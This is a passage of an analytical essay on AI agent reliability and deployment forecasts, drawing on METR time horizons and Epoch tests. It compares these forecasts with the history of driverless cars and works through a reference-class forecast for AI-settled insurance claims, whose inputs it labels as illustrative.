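Retries have the same weakness, because an agent can fail the same task every time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 repeated attempts at software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds half the time would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time,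 but these results show that estimate is too hopeful.

If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest, allowing three attempts at each task raises its overall success rate from 50% to about 63%. Unlimited attempts would not raise it above 67%. The user also needs a way to recognise the successful attempt.

### What METR's task lengths show

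METR summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed 50% or 80% of the time. It estimates how long a human expert takes on each task, then fits a curve to the agent's results to find this length. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are for people, not how long the agent can run.

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives GPT-5's horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If mistakes struck independently at a constant rate, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times the 50% one, or about 44 minutes. The shorter measured horizon fits METR's finding that GPT-5 reliably fails some tasks, including fairly short ones, and reliably succeeds at others.

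METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. But we can see what its curve would imply. If p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and h is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

p / (1 − p) = (h / t)^b.

GPT-5's two horizons give b ≈ 0.8. Extending the curve to 99% success gives tasks that take a person about half a minute.

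The same curve gives a rough estimate of how quickly agents add nines of reliability. Removing nine-tenths of the failures at a fixed task length requires h to grow about 17-fold, or roughly four doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, which would mean one more nine about every 16 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports a slower historical rate of 210 days per doubling, at which each nine would take more than two years. Both estimates are close to the two years per nine in the earlier example of a growing car fleet.

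The data support this calculation only weakly. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between 2 and 30 minutes, small gains in ability can produce large jumps in the horizon, and GPT-5's 80% horizon falls in that range.

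METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

By early 2026 the best agents were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, in which Cotra revisited one of her forecasts, puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. METR later warned that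 its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### Reliability and real work in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability directly. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general assistant tasks and on simulated customer service for an airline, and ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, its consistency on that task is

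(2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because users can at least learn not to trust it with the task. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36. The models became much more accurate over the two years, but their overall reliability improved only slightly. The overall reliability score also included how well they handled reworded instructions and technical faults, and whether their confidence matched their results.

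The customer-service agents improved more than the general assistants, and the newest models tested broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The test was small because only 26 of the airline tasks were free of known errors. Companies have since released several stronger models.

A score from a single run can hide how inconsistent an agent is. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and succeeds half the time on the rest, while another has a 90% chance of success on every task. Both average 90% on a single run. If runs are independent, the first agent would complete about 81% of tasks five times in a row, and the second about 59%. A company could avoid failures by giving the first agent only the tasks it always completes, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because it can fail at any task.

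Real work is harder to grade than a benchmark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of the regular work of the research group Epoch AI and graded it by the standards they apply to people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% of the available marks.

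A month later, Epoch tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, even though the two score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index. If the grading was the same in both rounds, Anthropic's model improved by 17 points in one release and OpenAI's did not improve.

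The models also ranked their own output above better human work. This suggests that an agent checking its own work can miss the same faults it missed when producing it.

METR reached a similar result in November 2026 with tasks that require judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives updated measurements, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 nevertheless reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier. The gap seems to be closing, but it started much wider than in coding.

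Company data suggest a large gap between AI agents' horizons on benchmarks and in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both horizons doubled every four months, real work would lag the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing more slowly than that.

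His benchmark figures are converted from a different index, not measured by METR, and people disagree about what the gap means. But according to Newsroom America, OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. OpenAI has little reason to invent this, since it sells the models.

### Supervised agents spread first

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants have spread widely despite these limits because a person usually approves their work before it takes effect. A robotaxi company can't have a person approve every manoeuvre.

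A short calculation shows why a company might accept so much human involvement. Let h be the time a person needs to do a task alone, r the time to review the agent's attempt, and p the chance that the attempt is good. If the person redoes every failed task, the average time is r + (1 − p)h. Using the agent saves time whenever

r < p × h.

A driverless taxi that needed a rescue on one ride in five would be useless, but a coding agent that fails as often can still save time. If a code change takes an hour by hand and 15 minutes to review, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time cuts the average from 60 minutes to 27, including the time spent redoing its failures by hand. The agent loses this advantage on tasks that take as long to review as to do, and on tasks where reviewers miss its mistakes.

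An agent under constant review resembles a Level 2 car, which steers itself while a person watches. An agent that issues refunds with nobody checking is closer to Level 4. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction when they argue that more independent agents should have to be more reliable. Cars that need a supervising driver also spread much faster than robotaxis, so on this point the driving record predicts quite well what happened with agents.

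Measures of business use seldom separate agents that work alone from agents that need help. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are over two years old and mostly describe chatbots. Revenue has since grown faster than many people expected. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, from 80,000 Hours, lists both exploding AI revenue and AI's continuing struggle to run a business among the year's main developments. Customers evidently pay for agents that need help, so revenue is poor evidence that agents can work alone.

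Agents are heavily used, but it is still unclear how much they speed up research. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study suggests AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic, but that experts think definitive answers about automated AI research are still far off.

### Which forecasts from 2025 have events overtaken?

Both optimists and sceptics have already had to revise their views. Several of the forecasts came with dates or numbers that we can check.

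| Forecast or claim | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Agents handle eight-hour software tasks at 50% success by August 2025 | GPT-5 managed 2 hours 17 minutes; Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026 | About 6 months late |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by the end of August 2025 | About 75% that month | Missed |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025: AI's effect on real software engineering seems modest | Coding assistants were in wide use by 2026, and a METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic | Probably out of date, though the size of the effect is unsettled |
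| Cotra, January 2026, mostly from the trend up to 2025: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February | Probably too low |
| Karpathy, October 2025: about a decade before agents can work like employees | No model met Epoch's employee standard in November 2026 | Open until 2035 |

The eight-hour forecast comes from Greenblatt, who found the arguments for such rapid progress reasonably compelling. He was wrong about the date, but his error was tiny compared with those in most driverless-car forecasts. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, also missed its early milestones. A commenter on tdo's post read the scenario's chart as showing a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025. Opus 4.5, released that November, had a 50% horizon of about five hours, so its 80% horizon was almost certainly much shorter than four hours.

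Progress continued despite these misses. Within weeks of her January forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. She reasoned that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks, which a team of agents could share. METR's older test suite could not measure horizons that long.

AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts earlier. Over three months, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that companies would rather keep than all their human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from its author's earlier estimate of about 15%. It also predicted that agents would handle software tasks worth years of human work by the end of 2026, but only where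 the results are easy and inexpensive to check.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated what AI can do and underestimated how much it will be used. In a second post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra scored her December 2024 forecasts for 2025. She had slightly overestimated benchmark results and greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. A forecaster who had applied the lesson of driverless cars, that good demonstrations earn little money for years, would also have underestimated revenue.

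Karpathy's forecast has nine years left, but his comparison of coding agents to schoolchildren already looks dated. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) says he thinks the latest models come close to most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, and that their remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors. He adds that most jobs involve more than computer work, so his view is compatible with Epoch's results.

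Narayanan said in April 2025 that it would be a "big shift", and would change his mind, if a general personal assistant could send emails and book flights well enough in 2025 or 2026 that people wanted to use it. The tests by Rabanser and colleagues suggest that agents were still too inconsistent for that in mid-2026, at least for bookings that nobody reviews, but they did not include models released since then.

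## How can a forecast of AI agent deployment use this record?

Planners of roads and railways can learn from past delays with reference-class forecasting, which sets aside the details of a new project and starts from how similar projects turned out. A forecaster can adapt this method to AI agents by adding steps that account for how their work differs from driving.

### How the method works for large projects

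Daniel Kahneman, one of the psychologists who named the planning fallacy, once helped write a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, recounts that everyone on the team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. When asked how similar teams had fared, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate but had ignored it. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

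Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, describes a method in which the planner chooses a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and finds the new project's place in it. British transport planners use the results to decide what percentage to add to a budget. In the first version of these percentages, a road planner who would accept a 50% risk of overspending had to add 15%, and one who would accept only a 20% risk had to add 32%. For rail, the figures were 40% and 57%.

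*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* compares 107 major projects and reports that the average overrun fell from 38% to 5% after planners began using reference class forecasting. Part of that fall may only reflect larger budgets, since a bigger budget reduces the overrun even if the project costs the same. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 studies and finds mostly favourable results, but they depended heavily on how closely the past projects resembled the new one. AI agents are an unfamiliar technology, and Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable class of past projects is harder to find for such technologies.

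The example is the share of routine US insurance claims that AI agents will settle without human review by the end of 2029. The inputs labelled as illustrations are invented, and a real forecaster would replace them.

### Step 1: fix the event and the measure

A forecaster has to define a "routine" insurance claim by features of the claim itself, before anyone knows whether an agent or a person will handle it. For example, routine claims could be those under $5,000 for damage to the customer's own car or home, with no injury and no sign of fraud at filing. If insurers could call a claim routine only after an agent had handled it successfully, the share of routine claims handled by agents would be close to 100% by definition. Car companies can similarly reach Level 4 by shrinking the area they serve.

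The measure is the share of routine claims closed between October and December 2029 that an AI agent decided without a person checking the decision first. Payments that older software makes by fixed rules don't count as agent decisions. Claims still count if insurers audit a sample of them afterwards, because a later audit doesn't change who made the decision.

The extent of human help is harder to determine. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* describes agents that process claims "autonomously under human oversight", which could mean that a person approves every payment or that nobody reviews any. The insurer Allianz launched a claims assistant for car insurance in Austria in 2024, less than two years after starting it as an experiment. The launch was quick, but the tool answers questions for human adjusters, so none of the claims they handle would count as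 autonomous.

Some of the human help that automated systems rely on stays hidden until something goes wrong. Brooks describes a power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked intersections. An AI agent that handles insurance claims might likewise ask a clerk to confirm photographs it is unsure about, and one hailstorm could bring thousands of requests in an afternoon.

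A claim should therefore count as reviewed if any person, including a contractor at a software supplier, answered a question about it before the decision. Suppose agents close 30 of every 100 routine claims and ask a person for help with 12 of those. The share closed without review is 18%, and a company that advertises 30% is including the claims that people helped with.

Someone also has to collect the figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's robotaxi interview, the superforecaster Dan Mayland says he checks whether the starting and final figures will be calculated the same way, and whether other companies will be as open as Waymo. For insurance claims, the forecaster could name a survey of the ten largest insurers in advance and state what happens to the forecast if some refuse to answer.

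### Step 2: build a base rate from the vehicle forecasts

A delay of three years means more for a one-year promise than for a ten-year one. The horizon ratio allows for this:

horizon ratio = time the event actually took / time predicted.

In 2012 Sergey Brin predicted that the public would have access to driverless cars within five years. It took eight years for a public service to open in one city, so the ratio of actual to forecast time is 8/5 = 1.6. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) uses nearly the same measure but subtracts 1, which makes Brin's forecast a 60% overrun. The ratio can be misleading for very short forecasts. A one-month job that takes three months scores 3, worse than Brin's 1.6, although it is only two months late and his forecast was three years late.

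Five of the fifteen company promises discussed earlier have come true, with an average ratio of 1.8. Multiplying every company's date by 1.8 would ignore the ten promises that are still unfulfilled. Statisticians call these cases censored because we know only that each final ratio will be higher than its value so far. Those values range from 1.8 for Nissan's affordable self-driving models to 8.4 for Tesla's drive across America.

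Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, keeps each patient in the count for as long as researchers observed them.

| Horizon ratio | Promise fulfilled at that ratio | Promises still in the count just before | Estimated share fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | Honda's Level 3 car | 15 | 7% |
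| 1.5 | Tesla's taxi without steering wheel or pedals | 14 | 13% |
| 1.5 | Aurora's driverless trucks | 13 | 20% |
| 1.6 | Brin's driverless cars for the public | 12 | 27% |
| 3.3 | Waymo's public taxi service | 5 | 41% |

All fifteen promises have been open long enough to reach a ratio of 1.6, so the first four rows are plain counts of successes. Six unfulfilled promises have not reached 3.3, so they drop out before the last row. One of the remaining five came true at 3.3, which cuts the estimated unfulfilled share by a fifth, from 73% to 59%. So fewer than half of the promises are likely to come true even if companies take three times as long as they said they would.

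The method assumes that promises that drop out are as likely to come true as those that stay. This is doubtful for Ford's taxi, because Ford abandoned it, but counting it as a permanent failure only lowers the last figure to 39%.

Suppose an insurers' association predicts in December 2026 that the share will reach 25% by the end of 2029. Multiplying that three-year wait by a ratio of 1.6 would move the date to autumn 2031. None of the fifteen vehicle promises came true on time, but fifteen cases are too few to conclude that the chance of an on-time result is zero. A common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a chance of 1/17, or about 6%.

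Software projects have kept to their schedules much better. In the UK government's data on 1,318 IT projects from several countries, about half finished late, and a fifth took more than 58% longer than planned. The 36 British projects did worse, with eight in ten late and a median overrun of 51%. These figures cover only completed projects, and switching on a system is easier than winning a quarter of a market.

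The chance of success is 6% if the reference class is autonomous vehicles and about 50% if it is IT projects, so the choice of class matters far more than any refinement of the statistics. Claims agents are software, but like robotaxis they have to work without a person watching, so both classes are relevant. Illustrative weights of two-thirds for vehicles and one-third for IT projects give a base rate of about 21%.

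### Step 3: break deployment into parts

Four conditions must hold before AI agents can settle many insurance claims without human review. An agent must be able to settle a typical claim and be reliable enough to work unsupervised. Insurers must connect it to their records and payment systems, and regulators and the insurers' own lawyers must approve its use. The share of claims settled without review then depends on how far that use expands.

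If each condition has an illustrative 70% chance of holding in time and the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is

0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

As with the Army's vehicles, conditions that are each likely to hold can be unlikely to hold together.

The conditions are probably not independent, because better models would help with several of them at once. Suppose there is an even chance of fast or slow AI progress. In the fast case each condition has a 90% chance of holding, and in the slow case 50%. The average for each is still 70%, but the chance of all four becomes

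0.5 × 0.9⁴ + 0.5 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 36%.

The chance that all four fail also rises, from under 1% to about 3%. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance of success would be 70%. Conditions can also be negatively correlated, for instance if very capable agents alarm regulators. *STEP*, an article about a British fusion-power programme, warns that project simulations tend to give ranges that are too narrow because they treat linked risks as independent.

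Breaking a forecast into parts can also mislead if there are too many parts. Ten independent conditions that each have a 70% chance of being met have less than a 3% chance of all being met, so a sceptic can get almost any low figure by splitting the work more finely. Limiting the list to conditions that could each block deployment on their own helps prevent this.

A forecast of expansion needs a growth rate rather than a yes or no. If, for example, agents settle 1% of routine claims without review at the end of 2026 and that share doubles every year, it will reach 8% by the end of 2029. To pass 25% by then, it would have to roughly triple every year.

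### Step 4: adjust for the differences from driving

The table replaces the generic 70% figures with illustrative ones for insurance claims. Each figure is the chance that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold, so correlation between them is already included.

| Condition | Difference from driving | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The agent mostly reads documents and photographs, which current models do well | 95% |
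| Reliability | Errors cost money instead of lives, but some are hard to notice | 75% |
| Integration | No cars or depots to pay for, but old record systems to connect | 75% |
| Approval | No separate permit for each city, but regulators care who decides | 75% |

Multiplying them gives about 40%.

Reliability gets only a small increase because insurance claims have problems that driving mostly lacks. Customers seldom complain when an insurer pays too much, so overpayments can go unreported for months. Fraudsters can also test the same agent repeatedly until they find a photograph or wording that it accepts, then use it on every insurer that has bought the same software.

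The approval figure reflects rules that discourage full automation without banning it. Decerto's *AI Claims Decisioning Framework 2026* (2026) reports that 24 states have adopted a model bulletin, or similar guidance, under which regulators should consider how much humans take part in an insurer's final decisions. An insurer can satisfy such a rule most easily by keeping a person in the process, even one who approves nearly everything. Decerto is a vendor arguing for a particular approach to automation, so a forecaster should read the bulletin too.

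Customers could also slow deployment. Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans surveyed in 2026 thought it a good idea for their insurer to use AI to improve its services. The share was 29% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, so the latest rise could easily reverse. Even in 2026, an insurer's open use of AI would put more than a third of respondents off buying its policies.

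Suppose, for illustration, that if all four conditions hold, there is a 50% chance that expansion takes the share past 25% by the deadline. The overall chance is then 0.40 × 0.50, or 20%.

### Step 5: state a distribution and say what would change it

The base rate gave 21% and the breakdown gave 20%. Their agreement is only weakly reassuring, because the same person chose the weights and the probabilities. A larger gap would have been a reason to look for the input that caused it.

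A single probability for 25% leaves out most of what a regulator or insurer would want to know, so the forecaster should give a probability distribution over the whole range.

| Share of routine claims settled without human review, late 2029 | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
| Under 1% | 25% |
| 1% to 5% | 28% |
| 5% to 25% | 27% |
| 25% to 50% | 14% |
| Over 50% | 6% |

The median is just under 5%, but there is one chance in five of a share at least five times as large.

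The forecaster should write down in advance which events would change these numbers. Suppose, for illustration, that a large insurer reports by the end of 2027 that agents closed 10% of its routine claims without help, and that such a report is three times as likely if agents will reach the 25% mark as it is if they won't. The odds of reaching the mark then triple from 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 to 0.75, and the probability rises from 20% to 43%.

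Other signs would lower the forecast. If the national share were still below 2% at the end of 2027, it would have to grow more than twelvefold in two years. A backlog of claims after a big storm could show that agents had been relying on uncounted staff. A state rule requiring a person to approve every refusal would matter less, since agents could still make the payments.

Reviewing the forecast every June and December would keep the forecaster from revising it only after dramatic headlines. The final review should wait until spring 2030, so that insurers have time to report on the last quarter of 2029.

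### Testing the procedure on robotaxis

In March 2018 Waymo promised a public self-driving taxi service by the end of the year. A forecaster at the time had little evidence for judging that promise. MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* had pointed out that Brin in 2012, Musk in 2014 and Google in 2015 all put the technology about five years away. By March 2018, only Brin's date had passed. Three of the fifteen promises had come due, and none had been met. The same correction as before gives Waymo a 1 in 5 chance of being on time.

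Waymo missed the date, so the low probability looks sensible. But no promise had yet been fulfilled, so the forecaster could not have estimated how long the delay would last. Waymo had promised to deliver within nine months and was 21 months late.

The procedure does worse if someone applies it carelessly in late 2023. By then fourteen of the fifteen promises had come due and none had been met on time, which gives a base rate of 1/16, or about 6%. A forecaster who used that figure as the chance that Waymo would serve ten American metropolitan areas by the end of 2026 would have been badly wrong, because Waymo passed ten in spring 2026.

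The 6% came from promises that something would arrive, but Waymo's service had already arrived. In step 3, the forecaster would have seen that Waymo had met the first four conditions in Phoenix and San Francisco, and that most of the remaining uncertainty was about expansion. That should have produced a much higher probability, though probably still below 50%, because Waymo had gone from one area to two in three years, which suggested about four by the end of 2026. Waymo now has 15. A forecaster needs separate base rates for first arrival and for growth, and a wide upper range for growth.

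### Modelling the timeline instead

Some researchers have tried to calculate deployment dates from engineering assumptions. In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, Perrone (2024), who runs a robotics company, combined estimates of computing power, test mileage, factory schedules and regulation. The paper's calculations put proper revenue service for robotaxis in 2051 and their broad adoption in 2081, with revenue service for driverless trucks in 2138.

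Waymo was already selling driverless rides, but Perrone did not count them because his definition of revenue service requires vehicles to operate with little or no remote help and in a wider range of conditions. The definition is legitimate, but a reader who wanted to know when the public could hail a driverless taxi could not learn that from the date 2051.

The long delays come mostly from his formula for the miles needed to make a vehicle safe enough:

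miles = (α × s / λ)^(1/β).

Here α sets the initial failure rate, s is the number of deaths in a fatal crash, λ is the target rate, and β describes how quickly failures become rarer with experience. For robotaxis, Perrone used α = 0.0001, s = 2, λ = 10⁻⁸ and β = 0.4, which gives 57 billion miles. At a billion real and simulated miles a year, that takes 51 years, after a small reduction because taxis face simpler conditions than private cars.

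If β is 0.5 instead, the requirement falls to 400 million miles, or about four months of testing. Broad adoption then moves from 2081 to about 2051, with computing power as the main delay. Perrone considers values from 0.3 to 0.5 plausible, so uncertainty about β alone can shift the date by thirty years. He presents the model as a baseline to update as data arrive, which is a fair use for it, but the dates deserve very little weight.

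*Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) takes a more modest approach, giving scenarios for each automation level's share of new registrations up to 2050. It builds them from interviews, earlier studies and Bass curves, which describe how a product spreads as some people buy it independently and others copy them. The study concludes that uncertainty remains high, partly because it applies one set of coefficients to the whole of the EU and the United Kingdom. Such curves could help with the expansion part of step 3, once there are a few years of real figures to fit.

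A forecaster can use a model to find which assumption matters most and a reference class to see how wrong people's assumptions have usually been. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a simulation study in which combining the two gave smaller errors than either alone.

### Where the procedure can go wrong

The fifteen promises probably over-represent famous failures, so lists compiled before the outcomes were known are fairer. Route Fifty (2017) collected companies' predictions in March of that year, and VentureBeat's *Self-driving car timeline for 11 top automakers* chose companies by size, not by how memorable their claims were. The executives' predictions in Brooks (2023) also date from March 2017, and their record is as poor as the fifteen promises', so selection can't fully explain the failures.

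The class is also small, with only fifteen promises from nine companies. According to the UK government's report, 20 to 30 similar projects are enough for useful results. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2017) compares 25 road projects with 863 others. The nine companies were also all trying to solve much the same problem. If that problem was unusually hard, the difficulty affected the whole class, and adding more car companies would not correct for it.

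Experience of failure can make estimates too pessimistic. *Critical factors influencing cost estimators' judgements on cost contingencies* reports that British highway estimators remember bad projects more strongly than good ones and then overestimate similar risks. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues that many estimates that seem optimistic may have other causes, such as the nature of the task. A forecaster who automatically adds 60% to every timeline could be correcting an error that a particular company has not made.

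Companies can also change their forecasts in response to the correction. Cantarelli and colleagues note that project sponsors may submit lower estimates if they know that someone will raise them later. Similarly, if investors routinely added time to every announced launch date, a chief executive could announce an earlier one.

The most serious danger of correcting a forecast for optimism is late preparation. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, in which correcting the cost estimates would have stopped some bad dams but also some worthwhile ones. Similarly, correcting a forecast of AI agents keeps people from preparing for deployments that don't happen, but also leaves them unprepared for some that do.

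The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. If preparing for an event costs c and prevents a loss of L, preparing is worthwhile when the event's probability exceeds c/L. Suppose a state regulator could spend $2 million on a system for auditing AI decisions, which would prevent $20 million in wrongful refusals if agents passed the 25% mark by the end of 2029. The threshold is then 10%, so the regulator should build the system if it uses the 20% forecast, but would wait if it used the 6% forecast taken from vehicles alone.

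Waiting for clearer evidence makes sense only if there will still be time to act on it. If the audit system takes two years to build, the regulator must decide by the end of 2027, even though the most informative figures may not be available until 2028 or 2029.
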